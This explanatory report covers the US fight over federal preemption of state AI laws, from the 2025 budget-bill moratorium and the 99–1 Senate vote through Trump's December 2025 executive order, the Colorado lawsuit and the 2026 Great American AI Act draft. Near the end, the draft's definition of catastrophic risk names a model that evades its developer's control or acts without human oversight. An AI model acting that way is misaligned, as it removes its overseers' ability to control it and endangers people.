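# Congress, the 2026 White House AI accord and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

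## How federal law can override state AI laws

Both Congress and state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. Several states have done so, but as of late November 2026 Congress had passed neither a general AI safety law nor a law overriding the state ones. When federal law displaces state law on the same matter, it is called preemption. President Donald Trump, many Republicans in Congress and parts of the AI industry want preemption because they object to what they call a "patchwork" of AI laws that differ from state to state. Opponents reply that preemption could leave AI companies with almost no oversight, because there are so few federal rules to replace the state laws.

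The fight over federal preemption intensified in 2025 with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The fight was still unresolved on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

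### The state laws at stake

Four state laws come up repeatedly in the preemption debate. One is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The largest of them must publish a document explaining how they assess and contain catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also notify the state of any "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with a federal draft. The law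 is deliberately light, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the legal think tank LawAI, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a bare document written in general terms.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. It still differs in that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write and enforce rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

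Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead targeted software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

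The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans developing AI systems for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. In July 2026, Bullock counted TRAIGA among the state measures already enacted.

### Three forms of preemption

Federal law can override state AI laws because the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, ranks the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law (Justia, *The Operation of the Supremacy Clause*). To decide whether a federal law overrides a state law, judges ask what Congress intended, according to *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023). Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states'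 traditional powers over health and safety, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

Congress can write into a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. How much state law it overrides depends on the exact wording. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, meaning bill text released for comment before formal introduction. It would bar, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Replacing "specifically regulating" with "relating to" would bar far more state laws.

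Under conflict preemption, federal law can override a state law even without an express preemption clause. A court finds a conflict when nobody could obey both laws at once. The Supreme Court gave the example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8 percent. A court can also find a conflict when a state law gets in the way of what Congress set out to achieve.

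The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, turned to this doctrine in July 2026. It proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The theory is that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may push a model into giving false answers, while federal law forbids deceiving consumers. This theory looks weak because, as Bullock (2025) had already pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Colorado's act covered only discrimination that was unlawful anyway, and nothing in it seemed to require an untrue output.

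Field preemption is the broadest kind. It applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is one such field. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) gives the Future of AI Innovation Act as an example for AI. That bill, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would make a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the hub for AI standards. Jung thinks the bill would let federal agencies fill the whole field and so exclude the states by implication. That seems doubtful, because the practices the center would help develop are voluntary, and the Supreme Court has refused to infer field preemption even from detailed, binding regulation alone.

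### Four ways to write the override

Most of the bills and proposals in the dispute follow one of four designs, or mix them.

A bare moratorium, such as the one proposed in 2025, bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time without putting a federal standard in their place. The 2025 proposal exempted "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI, though LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* found little agreement among experts on what the phrase would cover. Congress has deregulated by preemption before. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting back federal rules on the same matters. But it left many other state laws in place, including those on lost luggage and airport zoning, whereas the AI moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI.

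A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. Federal medical device law works much like one, since it bars states from setting requirements that differ from the federal ones. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, as they may with federal hazardous waste rules. Trahan called for "floor preemption" in November 2026.

The Great American AI Act is narrower. It would ban only state laws on building models and leave alone those on what happens once a model is in use.

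Suppose a state requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 3 days, while a federal law gives them 30.

| Design | The state's 3-day rule | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare moratorium | Unenforceable while the ban lasts | No report, since this design comes without the federal 30-day rule |
| Federal ceiling | Displaced | A federal report by day 30 |
| Federal floor | Stands | A state report by day 3 and a federal report by day 30 |
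| Ban on laws about building models, plus the 30-day rule | Displaced if it regulates building models; stands if it regulates their use | For building: a federal report by day 30. For use: a state report by day 3 as well |

The numbers are close to real ones. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and the Great American AI Act would allow 15 days for most incidents.

Suppose instead that Congress wrote the 30-day rule but said nothing about state laws. A company could obey both laws by reporting on day 3, so the impossibility in the avocado example would not arise. The state rule would probably survive, but that is not certain. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected state-law claims that a carmaker should have fitted a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of restraints. It did so even though the federal statute had a clause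 preserving liability under state common law. An AI company could similarly argue that Congress chose 30 days deliberately, to give engineers time to investigate. Lawmakers who want the federal rule to be a minimum that states can exceed would be safer saying so in the statute.

The ban on laws about building models is harder to interpret, because lawyers disagree about where building ends. The Great American AI Act's definition of "development" covers training a model, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training) and deciding whether it is safe to release. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect. If a company could comply with a child-safety law for chatbots only by training its model differently, the federal ban might override that law, even though it is addressed to the chatbot's operator. Bullock cites a Supreme Court ruling that struck down a California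 ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. On this reading, the Great American AI Act would almost certainly override the Texas law and Colorado's new one too.

A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock dropped the word "model". Few companies train models, but many build products on top of them, and most state AI laws regulate those products. A chatbot operator can meet a child-safety law with filters, warnings and account settings, without changing the model's weights. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on the use of any AI "system, product, or service".

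The reply is more persuasive on Colorado's law, because that law is mainly about decisions people make with finished software. But Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so neither side can cite a court ruling on those words. Both sides expect SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be preempted.

### Why an order or a pledge is not enough

The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders among the kinds of law that override state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), in a passage that the Tenth Amendment Center reproduces, the Supreme Court said the clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "preferences of federal officers". A president can direct the executive branch but needs more than that authority to void a state law.

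Trump signed his main order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and it was printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and deny the states that had them certain broadband funds. He also told the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look for ways to preempt state laws under their own powers. Trump acknowledged in the order that a national standard would need Congress.

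Each of these steps depends on Congress, the courts or the states. An agency's regulations can override state law only if Congress gave the agency that authority. The FCC's authority covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even without a federal statute, the task force can argue in court that a state law is unconstitutional because it burdens interstate trade too heavily, but a judge has to agree. Bullock considers that argument weak against the best-known state AI laws, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that such challenges generally need proof that a state meant to favor its own businesses. Broadband funding may matter more. More than $21 billion could be at stake, and a state short of cash might drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court over its share.

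A voluntary pledge has even less legal force. A company that promised the White House to report incidents within 30 days would still owe the state in the hypothetical example a report within 3 days, and the state could penalize it for missing that deadline.

### Routes through the Senate

That leaves an act of Congress. Both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. In the House, the Speaker can usually keep a bill from coming to a vote. A bill can get through the Senate in four ways.

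An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but most bills first need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. This lets 41 senators block a bill by filibuster. In late 2025 LawAI estimated that Republicans would need seven Democrats to pass a moratorium through this process. The majority leader can also decline to schedule a vote.

A senator can ask the Senate to pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, and it passes unless any senator objects. If one does, the bill can still go through the ordinary process, where its sponsors need floor time and 60 votes.

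Reconciliation is a budget procedure that limits debate time, so a bill can't be filibustered and can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Every provision has to change federal spending or revenue, and the change cannot be merely incidental to some other policy. Any senator can challenge a provision for failing this test. The presiding officer rules on the challenge, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on its rules. Keeping a provision that fails takes 60 votes.

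Reconciliation bills are limited to budget matters, and a ban on state AI laws is not obviously one. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the drafters of the 2025 moratorium shaped it to meet the reconciliation rules. In the final versions, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have risked their broadband funds by regulating AI. Even if a provision meets the rules, a simple majority can remove it by amendment.

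The last route is to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The filibuster still applies, but few members want to vote against the military, so Congress often adds unrelated measures to the bill. The negotiators of the final text, chiefly the leaders of the parties and of the two armed services committees, can most easily stop such a measure because they can leave it out. Once it is in the final text, opponents can stop it only by defeating the whole bill or persuading the president to veto it. Congress often finishes the NDAA in December. In an election year, that falls in the lame-duck session between the November vote and the start of the new Congress in January, when members who have lost their seats can still vote.

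## The 2025 attempts to stop state AI laws

Supporters of preemption tried two of these routes in 2025. House Republicans put a moratorium in that year's budget bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July. In November, House leaders and the White House tried to get preemption into the defense bill but gave up after about two weeks. Trump signed his executive order nine days later.

### The House moratorium

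The budget bill was the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried most of Trump's tax and spending plans. Section 43201 of *H.R. 1*, the version the House passed, gave the Commerce Department $500 million for AI and new computer systems. It also imposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced most of them until 2035.

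The definitions were broad. An ordinary credit score would seem to count as an automated decision system, which was defined as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

Shortly before the vote, House Republicans added an exemption to the moratorium for any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson said the exemption would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

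The other exemption was harder to use. A law qualified if its main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, it placed no special requirements on AI, and any fee it charged was reasonable and applied equally to comparable software. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. A general consumer protection law treats AI like other software, but its main purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy, so it would have failed the first condition. Obernolte, who defended the moratorium at a House hearing the day before the vote, said that states would be free to enforce consumer protection laws that did not target AI. A court might have agreed with him, for instance by deciding that such laws do not "regulate" AI, but the exemption gave his view little support. By late June the Senate's text treated general applicability as a separate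 ground for exemption.

At the same hearing, Obernolte argued that states with their own privacy laws had resisted a federal one, and that a moratorium would prevent the same resistance to a federal AI law. Trahan, who drafted the Great American AI Act with him a year later, objected to giving technology companies "blanket immunity".

The House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium, but the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the House floor, defeated her attempt. The House vote is therefore weak evidence of how much support the moratorium itself had, especially since most of the public argument was about taxes and spending.

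### The Senate ties it to broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium had to meet the reconciliation rules. On 5 June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version linked to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet service. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the new version as a funding condition. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure, available only to states that paused their AI rules.

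In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress reads the June text differently, as still binding every state, whether or not it took the money. The Senate drafters had also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. The think tank says this could have blocked, for example, a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to images made with AI.

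The Commerce Department could also have taken back existing broadband grants from a state that broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). The government had already committed the BEAD program's $42.45 billion to the states, and some had begun spending it.

After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the provision. The text that the committee released on 25 June called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the broadband money. The Center for American Progress reported that these changes satisfied the parliamentarian. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, put the figure at $42 billion. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium, told Axios (2025)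 that the administration could rescind existing grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause.

Under the final wording, a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the new money, but that was still an awkward choice for a state with many rural residents waiting for an internet connection.

### A compromise that lasted less than a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had criticized the moratorium since May. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to suspend it before passing a national equivalent. On 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz. It would shorten the pause from ten years to five and list several kinds of state law as exempt, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

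The exemption covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary published that same night (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), concluded that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the deal. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock thought that a comma before the condition made it apply to every kind of law on the list, and that any company facing enforcement could probably sue to have a court decide the question.

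*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a defense of the deal from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, treated the new wording as a clarification that named some of the general laws already exempt. That reading fits a law against fraud, which applies to everyone, but fits less well with the ELVIS Act, the kind of law Blackburn had set out to protect.

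Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. She said in a statement that the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). On the Senate floor, she said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

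### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the provision. Its operative text, "Strike section 40012", took out the $500 million along with the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during the long series of amendment votes that comes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the provision. He voted after 4 a.m., and TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said the vote may have been a mistake. Tillis also opposed the budget bill as a whole. Cruz, who had written the Senate provision, voted to remove it.

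Even Cruz voted that way, so the count doesn't measure how many senators opposed a moratorium. Andrews counted four opponents among the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Blackburn, who had spoken against the provision from the start. If all four joined the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the amendment would have 51 votes, exactly a majority. If Blackburn had stayed with Cruz and nobody else had moved, it would have had 50 and failed on a tie. Her change of mind may therefore have decided the outcome. TIME reported that Republicans dropped the provision once they saw that they lacked the numbers. After that, voting to keep it would have gained a senator nothing and been awkward to explain to constituents. Cruz acknowledged on the floor that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark first reported by The Hill.

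According to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, the provision seemed likely to pass until a campaign by conservatives weakened support for it. Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, attacked it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Bannon said he had called Blackburn. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, organized a letter against it from a majority of Republican governors. Cantwell's account, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents.

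Groups representing manufacturers and retailers also wrote in support of the moratorium, and Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cruz blamed the moratorium's failure on "outside interests". According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he named China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, but not the Republican governors and legislators who had fought the provision.

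The budget bill's narrow support also hurt the moratorium's chances. The Senate passed the bill only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, and it then had to go back to the House, which had approved the earlier version by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the House members who said they would reject a final bill with the AI language. Republican leaders had little reason to risk Trump's main legislation for a provision that divided their party.

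The Center for American Progress blames the defeat on poor drafting and the workarounds that reconciliation required, and warns against taking the vote as proof that nearly all senators oppose preemption. The warning is fair, but drafting explains only part of the result. Blackburn said she objected because Congress had no protections ready to replace the state laws, a problem that better-worded exemptions would not have solved.

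### The defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, revived the idea in mid-November. Reports on 17 November said that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the NDAA, and Trump endorsed a national standard on social media the next day. Both chambers had already passed their versions of the defense bill without preemption, so supporters would have had to add it during the final negotiations. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that nobody had published a text or even said how long the preemption would last.

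David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the effort with the support of Republican leaders in Congress. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Some of the proposals would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal ones, so this attempt may have sought more than a moratorium. No text was public, so undecided members could not judge what the states would get in exchange.

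On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They included the attorneys general of Republican-led states such as Idaho, Mississippi, South Carolina and Louisiana, the home state of both Scalise and Speaker Johnson. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their request that Congress "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill. The attorneys general warned about AI scams, chatbots that behave inappropriately with children, and "delusional" outputs that endanger mental health. They argued that states had already passed laws on several of these problems and could respond to new ones faster than Congress.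 They did not object to federal regulation itself, and offered to help Congress write it.

Opposition also came from the left, where a supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of House Democrats, voted to oppose any preemption or moratorium in the defense bill.

The most immediate obstacle was the armed services committees in both chambers, whose members were negotiating the defense bill's final text and resisted adding AI to it. On 2 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was still looking for language that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in". The same day Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that leaders were looking at others. PYMNTS reported that he called the NDAA a bill "that you have to build a separate coalition on". A defense bill usually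 needs votes from both parties, so adding a provision that Democrats and some Republicans strongly opposed could break up its majority.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this loss might hurt the industry more than the one in July. The moratorium's supporters could blame the July loss on reconciliation rules and a rushed compromise. In November they had the president's public support and months to prepare, but they still did not get a vote.

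### The executive order of 11 December

A draft executive order on state AI laws had surfaced in November. Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold it while they tried to use the defense bill to block those laws. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 after that attempt ended.

In the order's opening section, Trump complained that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which is especially hard on start-ups. He also said that some of them, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, push "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state's borders. Section 2 makes it federal policy to maintain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump used this phrase in later sections as the test of which state laws to attack, but he did not define how much burden is too much.

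**The AI Litigation Task Force (section 3).** Trump gave the attorney general 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on any other ground the attorney general considers valid. It is to consult Sacks and other White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

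**The Commerce Department's list (section 4).** The secretary of commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified "onerous" laws and laws the task force should look at. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that would violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. The department could try to include a transparency law such as California's SB 53 on the second ground by arguing that it compelled companies to speak. The secretary could also list state laws that promote innovation.

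**Funding conditions (section 5).** By the same March deadline, the Commerce Department had to make states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left in the program after the administration cut the cost of building broadband networks. The instruction applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves open how much the department can withhold.

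Trump also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, over which it has some choice, and determine whether it could refuse them to states that enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Cruz's June plan similarly offered states federal funds in return for giving up enforcement, but Congress had removed it, so agencies would have to find authority for the exchange in the laws that created each grant.

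**The FCC and FTC (sections 6 and 7).** Trump ordered the chairman of the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department identified the onerous state laws, so a late list would delay the FCC too.

The FTC chairman was instructed to issue a policy statement by 11 March explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. This instruction led to the commission's July 2026 proposal, which includes a doubtful theory about Colorado's original act. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, and a court can disagree with it.

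**The request to Congress (section 8).** Trump told Sacks and the president's science adviser to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. There was no deadline. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable reforms to permitting
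- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
- other topics to be decided later

The child safety exemption meets one of Blackburn's objections without the burden test that had spoiled the June compromise. But the list omits her other concern, protecting artists' voices and likenesses, although Trump wrote in the opening section that the framework should respect copyrights. It also omits laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

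The exemptions restrict only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. Section 8 does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's child safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling such a law onerous and withholding money because of it.

### Counting the votes

None of the 2025 attempts gave supporters of preemption a clear win on the issue itself. The House approved the moratorium only as part of a much larger bill, the Senate removed it, and Cruz withdrew the compromise before a vote. The attempt to use the defense bill ended without a public text. It is therefore unknown how many members would have supported a moratorium on its own, but its prospects in the Senate look poor. If the four early Republican critics stayed opposed, an ordinary bill would need at least 11 Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and no Democrat voted to keep the July 2025 version.

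Even supporters of a moratorium disagreed about its chances. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, thought a separate moratorium bill would be "dead on arrival". The Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* described the narrower Cruz–Blackburn text as a possible way forward. Loesel's view fits the evidence better, since one of that text's two authors abandoned it within a day.

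Preemption could win more votes if it came with a federal standard. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had acted, which suggests that she might vote for a bill with real protections. Cantwell said after the July vote that removing the moratorium would let senators work on a national framework. Privacy law is a reason for caution, though. Congress has spent years on national privacy bills, and recent ones failed because members could not agree on how far to preempt the states, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank.

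## From lawsuits to bipartisan drafts, January to August 2026

In his December order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department's first case was against Colorado, which rewrote its law within weeks. By the summer the main effort had moved to Congress, where Obernolte and Trahan wrote two bills that combined preemption with binding federal rules for the largest AI companies.

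### The Justice Department joins xAI against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It wanted a federal court to block the state's 2024 AI Act, with its duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination, before the act took effect on 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against state AI rules. The move came more than three months after Trump's deadline for setting up the litigation task force, and the department joined a company's suit rather than starting its own.

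xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reported. If a court agreed, a state that told developers how to adjust a model's answers would be interfering with speech.

The Justice Department relied instead on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how far states may treat people differently because of race or sex. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe two claims. Colorado's act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent even unintended discrimination, such as by a hiring tool that learns from old records to rank men above women. The department claimed that this duty compels developers to discriminate, presumably because evening out the tool's results would require them to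 take sex into account. It also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

If the court had ruled for the department on the first claim, it would have found it hard to explain why the same reasoning did not threaten federal employment law, which also forbids some practices that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage. Neither claim would have worked against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not concern discrimination. xAI's free-speech argument might apply to those laws, because they require companies to publish information.

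The court paused enforcement of Colorado's act. On 14 May, twenty days after the department intervened, the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which dropped the duty of care. The AI Law Wiki (2026) describes the new law as an attempt to address the concerns that xAI and the department had raised. The suit probably hastened the change, but Colorado's legislators had doubts of their own and had already postponed the act in 2025.

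This was a practical success for the administration, since Colorado gave up the law that Trump had singled out in his order. But it set no precedent, because Colorado replaced the act before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The state also still has an AI law. Suing states one at a time would be slow, and cases against California and New York would need different arguments.

### The White House framework of March 2026

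The White House had already asked Congress to act. On 20 March 2026 it published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the legislative recommendations that Trump had requested in December. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists seven areas:

- child protection
- effects on communities
- intellectual property
- free speech
- innovation
- workforce development
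- federal preemption

Under the second heading, for instance, the White House wanted to speed up data center construction while protecting consumers from higher electricity rates. It hoped to advance legislation within a few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework is short and nonbinding. Crossan, Franco and Serafino call its proposed preemption "targeted" in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

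The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It made exceptions for generally applicable laws, such as those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and for zoning rules for data centers and rules on a state's own use of AI. It also wanted to keep states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

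Hardly anyone defends undue burdens, so the phrase can attract support without settling which state laws Congress should preempt. An AI company could say that SB 53's publication duties are an undue burden because dozens of states might each demand a slightly different document. California could reply that xAI has met those duties with only a general statement. Congress would have to decide who was right, or write "undue" into the statute and leave judges to decide, one state law at a time. The 2025 compromise between Cruz and Blackburn contained nearly the same words, and Blackburn abandoned it within a day.

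The exceptions are also open to argument. A general ban on child sexual abuse material would survive, but a child-safety law written for chatbots may not count as generally applicable because it applies only to AI. Although the White House raised some national security concerns, none of the framework's seven areas is devoted to catastrophic risk. If Congress had followed the framework closely, it could have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with comparable federal rules.

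Congress had passed no such law by the start of June, when Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models before their release.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that she decided to join him because of the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with groundbreaking cybersecurity abilities. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined in releasing the draft.

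The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* runs to 269 pages and includes long sections on education, jobs and research. Most of the dispute concerned its first title, which covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that had trained one would count as a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and as a large frontier developer if that revenue exceeded $500 million.

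Large frontier developers would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, much as they do in California. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available.
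- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its plan 30 days late could owe $30 million.

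Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would oversee the system, would license these outside auditors. The auditor would check whether the company was obeying the law and judge whether its safety measures were good enough.

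Under the draft, the measures are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This test could be easy to pass. If an auditor put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a popular model might well bring benefits worth more than that. The auditor would also largely be guessing at the probability, since there is no record of such disasters to calculate it from.

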